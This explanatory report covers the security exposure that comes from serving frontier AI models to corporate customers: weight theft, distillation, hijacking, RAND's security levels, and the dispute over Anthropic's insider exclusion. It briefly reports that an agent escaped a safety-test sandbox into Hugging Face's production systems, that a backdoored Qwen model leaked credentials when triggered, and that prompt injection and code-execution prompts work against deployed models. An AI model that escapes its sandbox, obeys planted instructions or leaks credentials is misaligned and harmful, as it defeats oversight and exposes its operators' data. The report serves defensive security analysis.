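# How deploying a frontier AI model to corporate customers widens access and cybersecurity exposure

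## How a frontier model reaches corporate customers

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic and the few other companies that build such models mostly sell access to them rather than copies. A bank or a software firm, for example, sends text over a network and gets back text, code or, increasingly, actions in other software. Corporate customers bring in much of the developers' revenue, and each way of reaching them puts more machines, accounts and people between the model and its user. An attacker can exploit any of these to steal the model, build a cheap imitation of it, use it without permission, or take over an instance already working inside a company.

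A developer guards a model's weights most closely. These are the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a full copy can run it without the developer. Customers of a closed model never get a copy, and Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, compares them to people who rent a car and may not look at the engine. The weights sit in the memory of an inference server, the machine that computes the model's answers. For a frontier model, this is usually a group of linked machines with many graphics processors. A running instance is the model at work on one task, with the data, tools and permissions that the customer has given it. Many instances can share one set of weights on one server. The customer's software sends requests through an API, an interface to a model that stays on the provider's servers. A credential, meaning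 a key, token or password, shows that the software or person may use the account.

### One request, two routes

A loan officer at a fictional bank, Calder Bank, asks an internal assistant to summarize a borrower's file. If the bank buys access to Claude directly from its developer, Anthropic, the officer's laptop sends the question to an application server that the bank runs. This server adds the bank's standing instructions and the loan file, attaches the bank's API key, and sends the request to Anthropic over an encrypted connection. Anthropic's front-end servers check the key and the account's limits, then pass the request to an inference server, where an instance of Claude reads the file and writes the summary. The summary returns to the officer by the same route, while the model's weights stay on the inference server.

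The bank's administrators, or an intruder in their place, could read the file and copy the key, but they could use the model only by sending it questions. Anthropic controls everything behind the API, so only its own staff and anyone who breaks into its systems could access the weights. The key matters a lot on this route. Amazon Web Services (AWS) notes in *Build AI agents that scale* that the direct API accepts only Anthropic's own keys and has no link to the access rules a customer has already set up on Amazon's cloud.

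Now suppose Calder Bank keeps its systems on AWS and calls Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform that offers models from many developers. The laptop and the application server work as before, except that the server signs the request with an AWS credential. AWS checks the signature against the bank's access rules, and an AWS inference server computes the summary. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* lists AWS as the operator of this whole stack, including the rate limits.

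For that to work, the model has to be on Amazon's machines already. AWS explains in *Data protection* that its Bedrock team owns one "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in each region where Bedrock operates (a region is a group of data centres in one area). After the developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into those accounts. The developer has no access to them, so it cannot see the logs, prompts or answers. This gives the bank privacy from Anthropic, but it also prevents Anthropic from monitoring the machines that run its model.

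It is harder for outsiders to establish what Amazon's staff could access. All Bedrock models run on an inference engine called Mantle. In *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, AWS claims that no operator from AWS, the customer or the developer can access customer data in it. Signed hardware measurements verify the software that handles the weights. This is AWS's account of its own product, and its firmest promise covers customers' data rather than developers' weights. That promise also has an exception. In *Data retention*, AWS reserves the right to have its staff review prompts to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, because Anthropic requires such review.

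When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, either that company or the model's developer may run the model. Anthropic sells Claude Platform on AWS, where AWS checks the customer's identity and collects the money while Anthropic runs the model. Google Cloud offers both arrangements, one that Google manages and one that Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* labels "Anthropic managed". On Microsoft's Azure, Microsoft operates inference for OpenAI's models, according to InfoQ (2026), while Anthropic operates it for Claude. Claude customers on Azure can choose whether Azure's or Anthropic's infrastructure handles the incoming request, the API and the computation, Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports.

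A model's weights sit on machines run by a company other than its developer when a customer uses Claude or an OpenAI model through Bedrock, Claude through the Google-managed service, or an OpenAI model through Azure. Claude on Azure is a mixed case because Microsoft provides the hardware and Anthropic operates the service.

Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* includes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. Its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* offers Azure hosting only for some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, and Anthropic serves the more capable Fable and Mythos from its own infrastructure. Anthropic has said that it wants to offer the same models under both options over time, so the gap on Azure may reflect the order of the rollout more than caution about running its strongest models on another company's machines.

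### Agents, vendors and isolated clouds

The loan summary is a simple case because the model only answers. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using other software along the way. Briefly's *As OpenAI hits 1 million business customers* describes ChatGPT's "company knowledge" feature, which lets the model draw on a firm's Slack messages, SharePoint sites and Google Drive files through links that developers and cloud companies call connectors. With Bedrock Managed Agents, Amazon (2026) gives each OpenAI-powered agent its own identity and runs it inside the customer's environment. Inference stays on Bedrock, so the customer gets no more access to the weights than before, but the agent can open files, run code and change records with whatever permissions its identity has. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, can also work directly in a program's interface when no API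 or connector exists.

Agents also work for long stretches without supervision. On Claude Platform on AWS, an agent session can run for six hours without user input before it needs fresh authentication, and Anthropic sets no such limit on its own platform. *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* (Larbi and Nardini, 2026) describes a protocol, in use at more than 150 organizations, that lets a Claude-powered agent delegate work to agents from other software suppliers. Part of Calder Bank's loan file could therefore go to an agent whose operator the loan officer doesn't know.

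Microsoft tells customers that a hosted model is just software in a virtual machine, with no special ability to break out of it. That is a fair description of a model that only computes answers, but it is less reassuring for agents that can use tools. Shivam recounts that in July 2026, an agent built on OpenAI's models escaped the sandbox of a safety test and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

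Many firms use a frontier model without a contract with its developer, because a vendor has built the model into a product. For example, Momentic tests its customers' software with Claude, which it reaches through Microsoft's platform, and processes millions of tokens (word fragments) a minute. The vendor holds the credential, and its customers' material passes through its systems. The developer may see one large account where there are hundreds of end users. A contractor who uses a client's key on a private laptop creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Short-lived keys limit the damage. Claude Platform on AWS lets a customer generate a key that expires within 12 hours and give it to a separate program, though long-lived keys remain available.

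Governments and regulated industries often need more separation than an ordinary cloud region provides. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 became available in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud set apart for US government work, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic directs customers to Bedrock, rather than to the AWS service it runs itself, if they need FedRAMP High (a US government security approval for cloud services) or the Defense Department's Impact Level 4 or 5. Some of the most sensitive customers therefore use models on servers that the developer does not operate.

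A developer can also host its model on the customer's own premises. Poolside, which develops coding models, documents deployments that run its models on graphics processors inside the customer's installation. The developer then has to protect its weights on hardware that the customer controls, possibly from the customer itself.

### How many customers, how many places

OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it had passed one million business customers. The count, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Marks 1 Million Business Customer Milestone*, includes every organization that pays for business use through ChatGPT for Work or the developer platform, and each counts as one customer regardless of size. OpenAI also reported more than seven million workplace seats for ChatGPT that year. By April 2026, more than four million people a week were using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, though not all of them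 at work. The first two figures are about a year old and are probably higher now.

The number of places offering these models has grown quickly too. In June 2026, Bedrock offered GPT-5.5 in one region, Ohio. By August, customers could have requests to the newer GPT-5.6 models routed automatically among regions around the world, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026). A day after that announcement, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026) announced that two of the three GPT-5.6 models were available from regions such as Mumbai and Hyderabad, for customers whose regulators want the processing done inside the country. GPT-6 Astra followed on Bedrock on September 8. Anthropic's models are at least as widely available. Its *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2, added on November 9, 2026, on Anthropic's own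 applications and platform and on all three large clouds.

Every region that runs the model needs a local copy of its weights. Customer demand is one reason to keep copies in several regions, and automatic routing is another. On the Google-managed service, customers can restrict a request to one specific region only with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. Newer models are served through endpoints that choose among several regions, so their weights must be available in several regions at once. The number of regions is only a rough guide to the number of copies, since one region may contain many inference servers.

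### Four exposures

Four kinds of loss can follow from all this.

| Exposure | What the attacker needs | What is lost | Can the loss be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Access to a machine, store or account that can read the weights, and a way to move a very large file out | The model itself, which the thief can run and alter without the developer | No. Nobody can recall a copy. |
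| Copying by distillation (training another model on this one's answers without permission) | Working accounts, usually many, and enough questions to collect useful answers | Part of the model's abilities, which reappear in a competitor's model, perhaps without the safeguards | No. The developer can close the accounts and stop further collection, but the answers are gone. |
| Unauthorized use | A stolen, shared or resold credential, or an account opened under a false identity | Computing time, often at a customer's expense, and the developer's say over who uses the model | Largely. The provider can cancel the credential, though not undo what the user did with it. |
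| Hijacking of a running instance | A way to put text in front of the model, such as an email, document or web page | Whatever data and actions the instance's permissions cover | In part. The customer can stop the instance and withdraw its permissions, but cannot call back leaked data. |

Only theft of the weights depends directly on where the inference servers are. A developer that kept its weights off other companies' machines would still face the other three threats, because they work through the accounts and permissions that make the product useful to customers. They also require far less skill than stealing weights. Hijacking may not even require a credential. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read while working. Cloud companies treat this as a routine hazard. Google Cloud sells a filter against it, and AWS advises customers to monitor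 for it.

One of the four risks can also lead to another. A hijacked coding agent may leak a credential, a stolen credential allows unauthorized use, and enough unauthorized use lets the attacker collect the answers needed for distillation. But none of these steps gives the attacker the model's weights, and a provider that notices in time can still stop the attack.

### Hosted access and published weights

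Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta has done with Llama and Google with Gemma. Anyone may download, run and change these "open-weight" models. The developer no longer has to worry about theft or unauthorized access to the model, but it permanently gives up control. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports on a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safety behaviour, and that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable".

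A provider can cut off access to a model it hosts, but not to copies already on thousands of private hard disks. In the summer of 2026, a US Commerce Department directive temporarily restricted access to two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after the government lifted the restriction.

Hosted models are not necessarily safer for every customer. Microsoft and NVIDIA write that openness alone does not determine a system's risk, and central control has drawbacks for defenders. According to NVIDIA, when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, closed AI services blocked parts of the forensic work because they could not tell the investigators from the attackers. Hugging Face reportedly turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. NVIDIA has an interest in the argument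 because it campaigns for open models, but any provider that filters requests about hacking faces this difficulty.

Running a model in-house does not remove the danger of hijacking, and it adds the risk that somebody tampered with the file before it arrived. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. When they ran the model through OpenAI's Codex software and the backdoor was triggered, the model leaked the project's credentials.

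A stolen closed model would be in the same position as a published one, but its developer would not have prepared for the release. A developer that plans to publish can choose which model to release and test how it behaves once users strip its safeguards. The makers of the strongest closed models rely partly on protections outside the weights. Anthropic checks requests to its most capable models with real-time classifiers, and keeps records of their use because some kinds of misuse show up only across many requests. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without these protections, which stay on the provider's servers.

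## Threat analyses of how serving customers exposes a model's weights

How much serving customers increases the risk of weight theft depends on who wants the weights and what they can do to get them. Later work on this question builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), a US non-profit research organization.

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and read the public record of past break-ins. It then listed the ways an attacker might reach and copy the weights. The team kept a method if there was evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The experts scored how feasible each method was for attackers of different strengths, and some of them debated the scores in workshops.

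The final list has 38 "attack vectors" in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as picking up signals that leak from hardware), physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers, and using people through bribery, blackmail or planted job candidates. According to the main text, eight of the 38 are probably feasible only for states, but an overview figure in the same report puts the number at about a dozen.

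### Attackers and security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into classes, from hobbyists to the most capable governments. Each class has a matching security level, at which a system can probably hold off that class and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attacker | Some of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000 | Encrypted weights, a log of who accessed them, multifactor authentication |
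| SL2 | Professional opportunists: one capable person, several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, searches for stray copies, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders: ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million, or an employee with far fewer resources | A few central storage sites, software that lets staff use the weights without reading them out, two independent layers of defence |
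| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Physically separate storage, a hardware cap on outgoing data (an egress limit), confidential computing (hardware that keeps data encrypted in use), four layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Complete isolation from outside networks except for production use, armed guards, eight layers |

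A layer counts as independent only if it should hold after all the others have failed. The levels are cumulative. The move from SL2 to SL3 matters a lot for a company with many employees because SL2 does not address insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

RAND offered these lists of controls for calibration, not as a standard that a company could pass or fail. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details of SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

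### What customers add

RAND considered five settings where a developer must protect its weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, a public API, and deployment on a customer's premises. The first three exist even if the developer never sells anything. RAND did not sort its attack vectors by setting, but most of them clearly don't depend on the developer having customers. An attacker can trick an engineer into giving up a password, bribe a researcher, slip malicious code into a software library, or buy a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Training also leaves behind intermediate copies of the model, and a researcher's temporary copy may remain after it is no longer needed without the security team knowing.

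Only three of RAND's 38 attack vectors, all in the AI category, require querying the model. Employees could try them on an internal system, but a public API opens them to anyone with an account. One is distillation, and another is model extraction, in which the attacker works out the weights from a large number of answers. Researchers have used ordinary API access to recover one part of the weights of several OpenAI models. RAND's experts rated the feasibility of the wider threat anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible. RAND estimated that even a limit of 100 tokens a second per credential would probably make a full extraction take months.

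The third is a prompt that leads to code execution. MathGPT, an application built on OpenAI's GPT-3, turned users' questions into Python code and ran it. A user got it to produce code that exposed its environment variables, which often contain secrets. The user did not get the weights, and the failure was in how the application handled the model's code. RAND includes such attacks because they can be one step in a longer operation.

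A larger group of attack vectors would exist even without customers but grows with the business. Each new serving site adds another copy to configure correctly, another building to guard and more technicians to trust. Serving software has also had serious flaws. In January 2024, researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, which let a malicious program read data that another program had left in a graphics processor's memory, possibly including weights. Such a flaw is more dangerous on hardware that several organizations share. A site's location also affects the risk. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country, and RAND lists military takeover as a separate vector.

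Storing copies of the weights on another company's cloud makes RAND's higher security levels harder to meet. At SL3, RAND wanted cloud-held weights on a network reserved for sensitive data and on machines that no other organization uses, and it ruled out access to the weights by any third-party service. Amazon's Bedrock, where AWS holds the copies, appears to conflict with the ban on third-party access, although AWS's limits on its own operators may serve the same purpose. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4 at all, but that a more specialized service might. However, large cloud companies' data centres already have guards and access controls that a small developer might struggle to match, and RAND advised companies at the lower levels to rely on established products instead of building their own.

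### Why a connected model was out of reach of SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The argument is that customers expect the model to answer at any hour, so the servers that hold its weights need a permanent connection to the outside world, and that connection runs through software with undiscovered flaws.

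An attacker with two zero-days may get past one or two barriers before the monitoring detects them, while an attacker with 50 can defeat the monitoring as well. Leading states probably have access to that many, and the flaws stay usable for a long time. Earlier RAND research found a median of five years between an exploit developer discovering a zero-day and an outside party detecting it. A state can also cheaply reuse tools it has already built, so the full cost of developing an attack is a poor guide to whether it will happen.

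More layers of software therefore help less and less, so RAND turned to isolation. Its SL5 design keeps training, and at least the research that needs direct access to the weights, on a network with no outside connection, and allows no more than 50 gigabytes to leave it each month. A model that serves customers can't be isolated this way, so for production RAND proposed a sealed, tamperproof device that would hold the weights and compute answers but have no way to release the weights. Banks and certificate authorities protect their most important cryptographic keys with similar but much simpler devices. RAND knew of no such device for frontier models and concluded that SL5 was not currently possible.

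That judgment applied to the tools of 2024 and left open whether better hardware could change the answer. Isolation is also imperfect. One expert told RAND that classified networks meant to have no outside connection still made unintended contact about 300 times a year.

### What later work has added

The more recent publications mostly try to make SL5 achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is the first version of a standard for data centres. It concentrates on work that a company has to plan years ahead, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware, which suggests that SL5 remains a building project. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a joint effort with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers.

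The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has published *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by members of RAND's team for a rapid national effort to reach SL5. In it, Sella Nevo argues that market forces alone won't produce enough security, even though AI companies have strong reasons to protect their property. The proposal also warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If so, the budgets in RAND's attacker classes are already out of date, because they measure an operation by what a number of skilled people could do in a given time. The agent that got into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026 shows that this concern is not only theoretical.

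A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examined how to protect the techniques behind a model rather than its weights, and found 44 attack vectors. Participants rated human and organizational weaknesses as highly feasible for attackers of every class to exploit. A researcher can give away a technique in conversation, but not terabytes of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider weights easier to protect because a developer can gather them on secured servers. Each additional site that serves the model reduces that advantage.

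These works do not independently confirm the 2024 analysis. Nevo co-wrote both RAND reports and the sprint proposal, and Thiergart and colleagues took the idea of SL5 from RAND. Dan Lahav, another author of the 2024 report, runs the security company Irregular. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* page repeats the 2024 findings without newer estimates.

### The arithmetic of many sites

An attacker needs to copy a model's weights from only one site to obtain them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer keeps its weights at n sites, and each site has a 1% chance per year of theft. If thefts at different sites are independent, the chance that all the sites stay safe for a year is 0.99^n, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99^n, or about 18% for 20 sites and 39% for 50.

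Real sites are not independent, and different assumptions change the answer a great deal.

| Assumption about yearly risk | 20 sites | 50 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1% at each site, all independent | 18% | 39% |
| 0.5% from one flaw common to all sites, plus 0.5% separately at each | 10% | 23% |
| 1% from one common flaw and nothing else | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% at each site, all independent | 2% | 5% |
| 5% at one weak site, 0.1% at each of the others | 7% | 10% |

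In the third row, a single bug in the serving software opens every site, so adding sites doesn't change the chance of a theft as long as the bug itself stays equally unlikely. But more sites give attackers more places to find the bug, and leave the developer more machines to repair once it is known. A common flaw also makes an attack harder to contain, because moving customers to another region doesn't get them away from it.

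Common design can also help the developer. If the company puts its effort into one well-defended kind of site and copies it everywhere, it may reach the fourth row, where 50 sites together are safer than six of the original ones. It could easily lose that gain, because a single neglected site doubles the total risk for 50 sites, as the last row shows, and a sensible attacker would look for that site. RAND likewise says that stray copies can undo otherwise comprehensive security.

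The formula also treats each site as if it faced its own attackers. When the developer opens another region, an intelligence agency with enough people for one operation can still run only one, but it has more targets to choose from. The wider choice helps it most when some sites are less secure than others.

Nobody has published a measured value for the 1%, and one can't be derived from RAND's scores. These run from 1 to 5 and rate how likely a single operation is to carry out one kind of attack, which may be only one step towards the weights. In most cases, they assume an average technology company with SL1 security and an attacker who is the most capable in its class. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND describes the results as a conceptual centre of the opinions it heard rather than true averages.

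Expert judgment is better suited to finding attack routes that a security team has overlooked and to ranking attackers. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, and they agreed more about weak attackers than about states. They disagreed widely about physical access, suppliers and the use of people, where the number of sites probably matters most. Many of them worked for the companies whose security was in question, so they knew the systems from the inside but had reasons to prefer some answers to others.

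### How much of the risk comes from deployment

Only the risk that serving customers adds should count against deployment, and a developer could object that this analysis includes risks it would run anyway. Its researchers need the weights every day, and its engineers can make mistakes or take bribes whether or not it serves customers. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk but disagreed over how many people should have access. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also noted that popular software for debugging and for studying how models work gives its users the full weights.

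The objection is sound, and the example can account for it. Suppose b is the yearly chance of theft through staff and research systems, and d is the yearly chance through serving sites. If the two are independent, the total chance is 1 − (1 − b)(1 − d), and deployment adds (1 − b)d. For the 20 independent sites in the earlier example, d is 18%. If b is 10%, deployment adds about 16 percentage points. If b is 50%, as it might be for a highly capable state that has made the model a priority, deployment adds only 9 points, because in half the cases the thief would have succeeded without it.

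Deployment therefore matters most where the rest of the company is well protected. If a developer moves its research onto an isolated network but keeps serving from 50 ordinary data centres, most of the remaining risk comes from the copies that serve customers. Deployment also matters more for moderately capable attackers, who may be unable to recruit an employee but can open an account or find a badly configured server.

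Commercial pressure adds risk beyond that from the number of sites. At SL5, RAND wants security rules to hold even while the service is down, because an attacker may disrupt an important system on purpose, hoping that staff will connect an unapproved device in the rush to repair it. Staff are more tempted to do this when thousands of companies are waiting for the service to return. Hosting on a partner's cloud also adds possible insiders, including, on one view, the cloud company's own executives. But customers' money also pays for the defence, including a security team that RAND puts at about 100 people or more for SL4.

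### Known leaks and thefts

In 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Its sources describe leaks of a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in January 2024, the second of which Mistral's chief executive confirmed. These cases show that weights can leak, but not that an attacker broke into a server that was answering customers' requests. RAND cites no confirmed case of such a break-in, but its evidence ends in mid-2024 and one may have happened since.

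A lack of confirmed thefts would be weak evidence of safety. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. Most of these skilled intruders stay inside a system for years before anyone finds them. A thief's private use of the model wouldn't show up in the developer's records either.

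## Published commitments and the dispute over cloud partners

In May 2025, Anthropic set out which attackers should be unable to steal its model weights. Six months later, a critic argued that the company was probably breaking this promise by keeping copies of the weights in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. Much of the dispute concerns whether a cloud company's own staff count as attackers. Any developer that sells access to its models through cloud companies has to answer the same question.

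### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Anthropic calls the promise its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard. It was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The standard was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company introduced the Level 3 standard with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the standard, but it could not rule that out, and its policy at the time required it to treat such a model as having crossed the threshold for it.

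The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state hacking programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that single out Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with state-level resources and the ability to build new attacks from zero-days.

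A footnote limited Anthropic's promise about employees to guarding against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights. It excluded insiders compromised by a state and "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to those systems or can request it for a limited time. The distinction depends on access rather than skill, so a junior engineer with standing access counts as sophisticated. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to protect against insiders as well as crime syndicates.

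The exclusion was new. Until May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's version log. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards) is more likely to cause than a theft. Anthropic also thought only a small number of employees could carry out a theft. This reasoning applies better to terrorists than to a rival company, which would want the model for itself and need only one copy.

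Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are large, a low enough limit would give the security team time to notice a theft and stop it. In 2025, Anthropic called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them. At the time, 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just inside the 5–10% the standard called for.

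The standard protects the weights themselves, so it does not promise protection from distillation. In October 2024, Anthropic had removed a distillation commitment from its lower standard, ASL-2, because the models stored under it had not yet reached dangerous capabilities.

The standard has only one sentence on models in a partner's environment, which requires Anthropic to document how those models will meet the other criteria even if the partner has different safeguards. The launch report goes a little further and requires partners to have equivalent controls. Its examples include multifactor authentication, code review by several people, audit logs, penetration testing and protection against insider threats, but not egress limits or physical security. The list is not exhaustive, so partners may well have both, but an outsider cannot tell.

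If Anthropic failed to meet the standard, the policy required it to find interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If it could not, it would delete the weights.

### The case against Anthropic

The critic made the argument public in November 2025, when Microsoft announced that it would offer Claude. Amazon and Google already offered Claude in many regions, so copies of the weights had to be in many of their data centres. As far as the critic could tell, these data centres lacked the extra precautions of a high-security government cloud.

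A senior executive at one of these companies who wanted the weights could order a team to get them. The executive's authority could get the team into the building and past the company's own supervision, and the team could then spend as long as it liked with a machine running Claude. The critic thought a competent team with this much physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty. As evidence, the critic cited a paper in which Anthropic itself described what data centres would need to do to prevent this. Most of those measures were not yet standard practice.

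The standard's list of covered attackers includes corporate espionage teams, with no exception for those that work for a partner. The standard does exclude about ten groups with state-level resources, but the critic rejected applying that exclusion to partners because a team with its employer's permission to enter the building would not need zero-days. It would also be hard to limit the exclusion to ten organizations if Amazon and Google qualified.

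The critic thought such a theft was unlikely, guessing that there was about a 6% chance of any of the three companies finding an attempt worth the risk within a year. The critic also did not consider hosting Claude on cloud platforms especially reckless. The critic objected that Anthropic had promised something it was not doing, so outsiders should not rely on its policy to predict its behaviour.

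### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including the clouds. The officer said Anthropic had made no exceptions for the partners in question, but declined to discuss any of them specifically. In a later message, which the critic relayed, the officer said the May 14 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

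Another member of Anthropic's staff defended that exclusion at greater length. The staff member argued that an insider is anyone with authorized access, regardless of employer, which is close to how the US government's cybersecurity agency uses the word. They said insiders are hard to defend against for the same reasons everywhere, and that companies already have an interest in vetting them and keeping their number small. They also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, and thought ASL-3 was mainly about individual terrorists and small groups.

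The critic answered that everyone they had asked outside Anthropic took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. On the broader reading, the excluded group might number 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of the 50 to 100 a reader would expect. The staff member disputed these figures and thought fewer people had authorized access at the partners than at Anthropic.

The critic pointed out that the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, which is much broader than permission to use the weights. A data-centre technician may have access to the systems without that permission. The staff member acknowledged having had permission to use the weights in mind, and could not explain why the policy used the broader wording. The promise therefore did cover partner employees who can reach the machines but have no authorized access to the weights. The staff member had the impression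 that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but had not followed all the details of how the company vetted its partners' security.

### The word or the hardware

Three definitions of "insider" came up in this exchange, and they lead to different results for the same people at a cloud company.

| Person at the cloud company | Anyone with access to the machines is a sophisticated insider | Only people authorized to access the weights are | Only Anthropic's own staff can be insiders |
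|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with authorized access to the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |
| Technician who can open the server but has no authorized access to the weights | Excluded | Covered | Covered |
| Executive who can order staff to provide access | Probably excluded | Covered, unless also authorized | Covered |
| Office worker who cannot reach the machines | Covered | Covered | Covered |

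The definition settles the dispute only in the first column, where Anthropic keeps its promise because the promise excludes almost everyone the critic was worried about. In the other two columns, the promise covers attacks by the technician and usually the executive, and whether Anthropic can withstand them depends on how hard it is to extract the weights from a running server. Since Anthropic's own staff member ended up in the middle column, the dispute depends more on physical security than on the meaning of "insider".

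The policy's text favors the critic's reading of the word "insider". The footnote is attached to the phrase "internal employees", and the changelog attributes the exclusion to the small number of "employees" who could steal a model. The launch report also classifies attacks on cloud providers as attacks on Anthropic's supply chain, separate from attacks by people with limited access of their own. But the footnote defines insiders by their access and does not mention their employer. The launch report also requires partners to guard against insider threats, so Anthropic was willing to use the term for people at other companies.

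Even if the critic is right about the word, that would not prove that Anthropic broke its policy. The critic inferred weak hardware protection from general experience with physical attacks and from Anthropic's paper on what data centres still needed to do, not from a test of a server that holds Claude's weights.

Defenders of the cloud companies pointed to AWS's Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines, which has no mechanism for AWS staff to log in and read customers' data. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design and found no gaps in AWS's claims. This greatly reduces the threat from a technician trying to log in, but it is weaker evidence of protection against a well-equipped team that can take the machine apart. It also does not cover Google's or Microsoft's hardware. Confidential computing could narrow the disagreement, depending on how well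 it resists attackers with physical access to the machine.

The two sides also disagreed about how much deterrence should count. A cloud company that stole a partner's weights would probably be committing a crime, and could lose far more than it gained if caught. That is a good reason to expect no theft, but the standard listed types of attacker regardless of their motivation. If Anthropic was relying on its partners' fear of getting caught, it could have written that into the policy. However, Anthropic committed only to being "highly protected" against "most" attackers, which is less than a guarantee against every team on the list.

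### What changed in 2026

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions relied on what Anthropic calls if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the industry, and Anthropic does not commit to meeting the recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

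Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, has no list of attackers and no clause about partners' environments. Anthropic now promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections against the dangers they were designed for. It says these protections include "a number of noteworthy security controls". The staff member who defended the insider exclusion had offered to push for a clearer definition in the next version, but Anthropic instead dropped the passage that needed clarifying. It now considers fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid.

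This makes the critic's argument harder to repeat. In 2025, a critic only had to show that a type of attacker on the list could reach the weights. Now a critic would have to show that Anthropic had weakened an existing control, and outsiders know little about those controls. The policy no longer states that partners must have equivalent security, though this requirement presumably survives as one of the protections Anthropic must maintain. A designated officer still checks major contracts, including deployment partnerships, against the policy, but the policy now contains fewer specific terms.

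The industry recommendations are much more ambitious. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, the recommended security is roughly in line with RAND's SL4. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. The difference matters for cloud hosting because RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not reach SL4.

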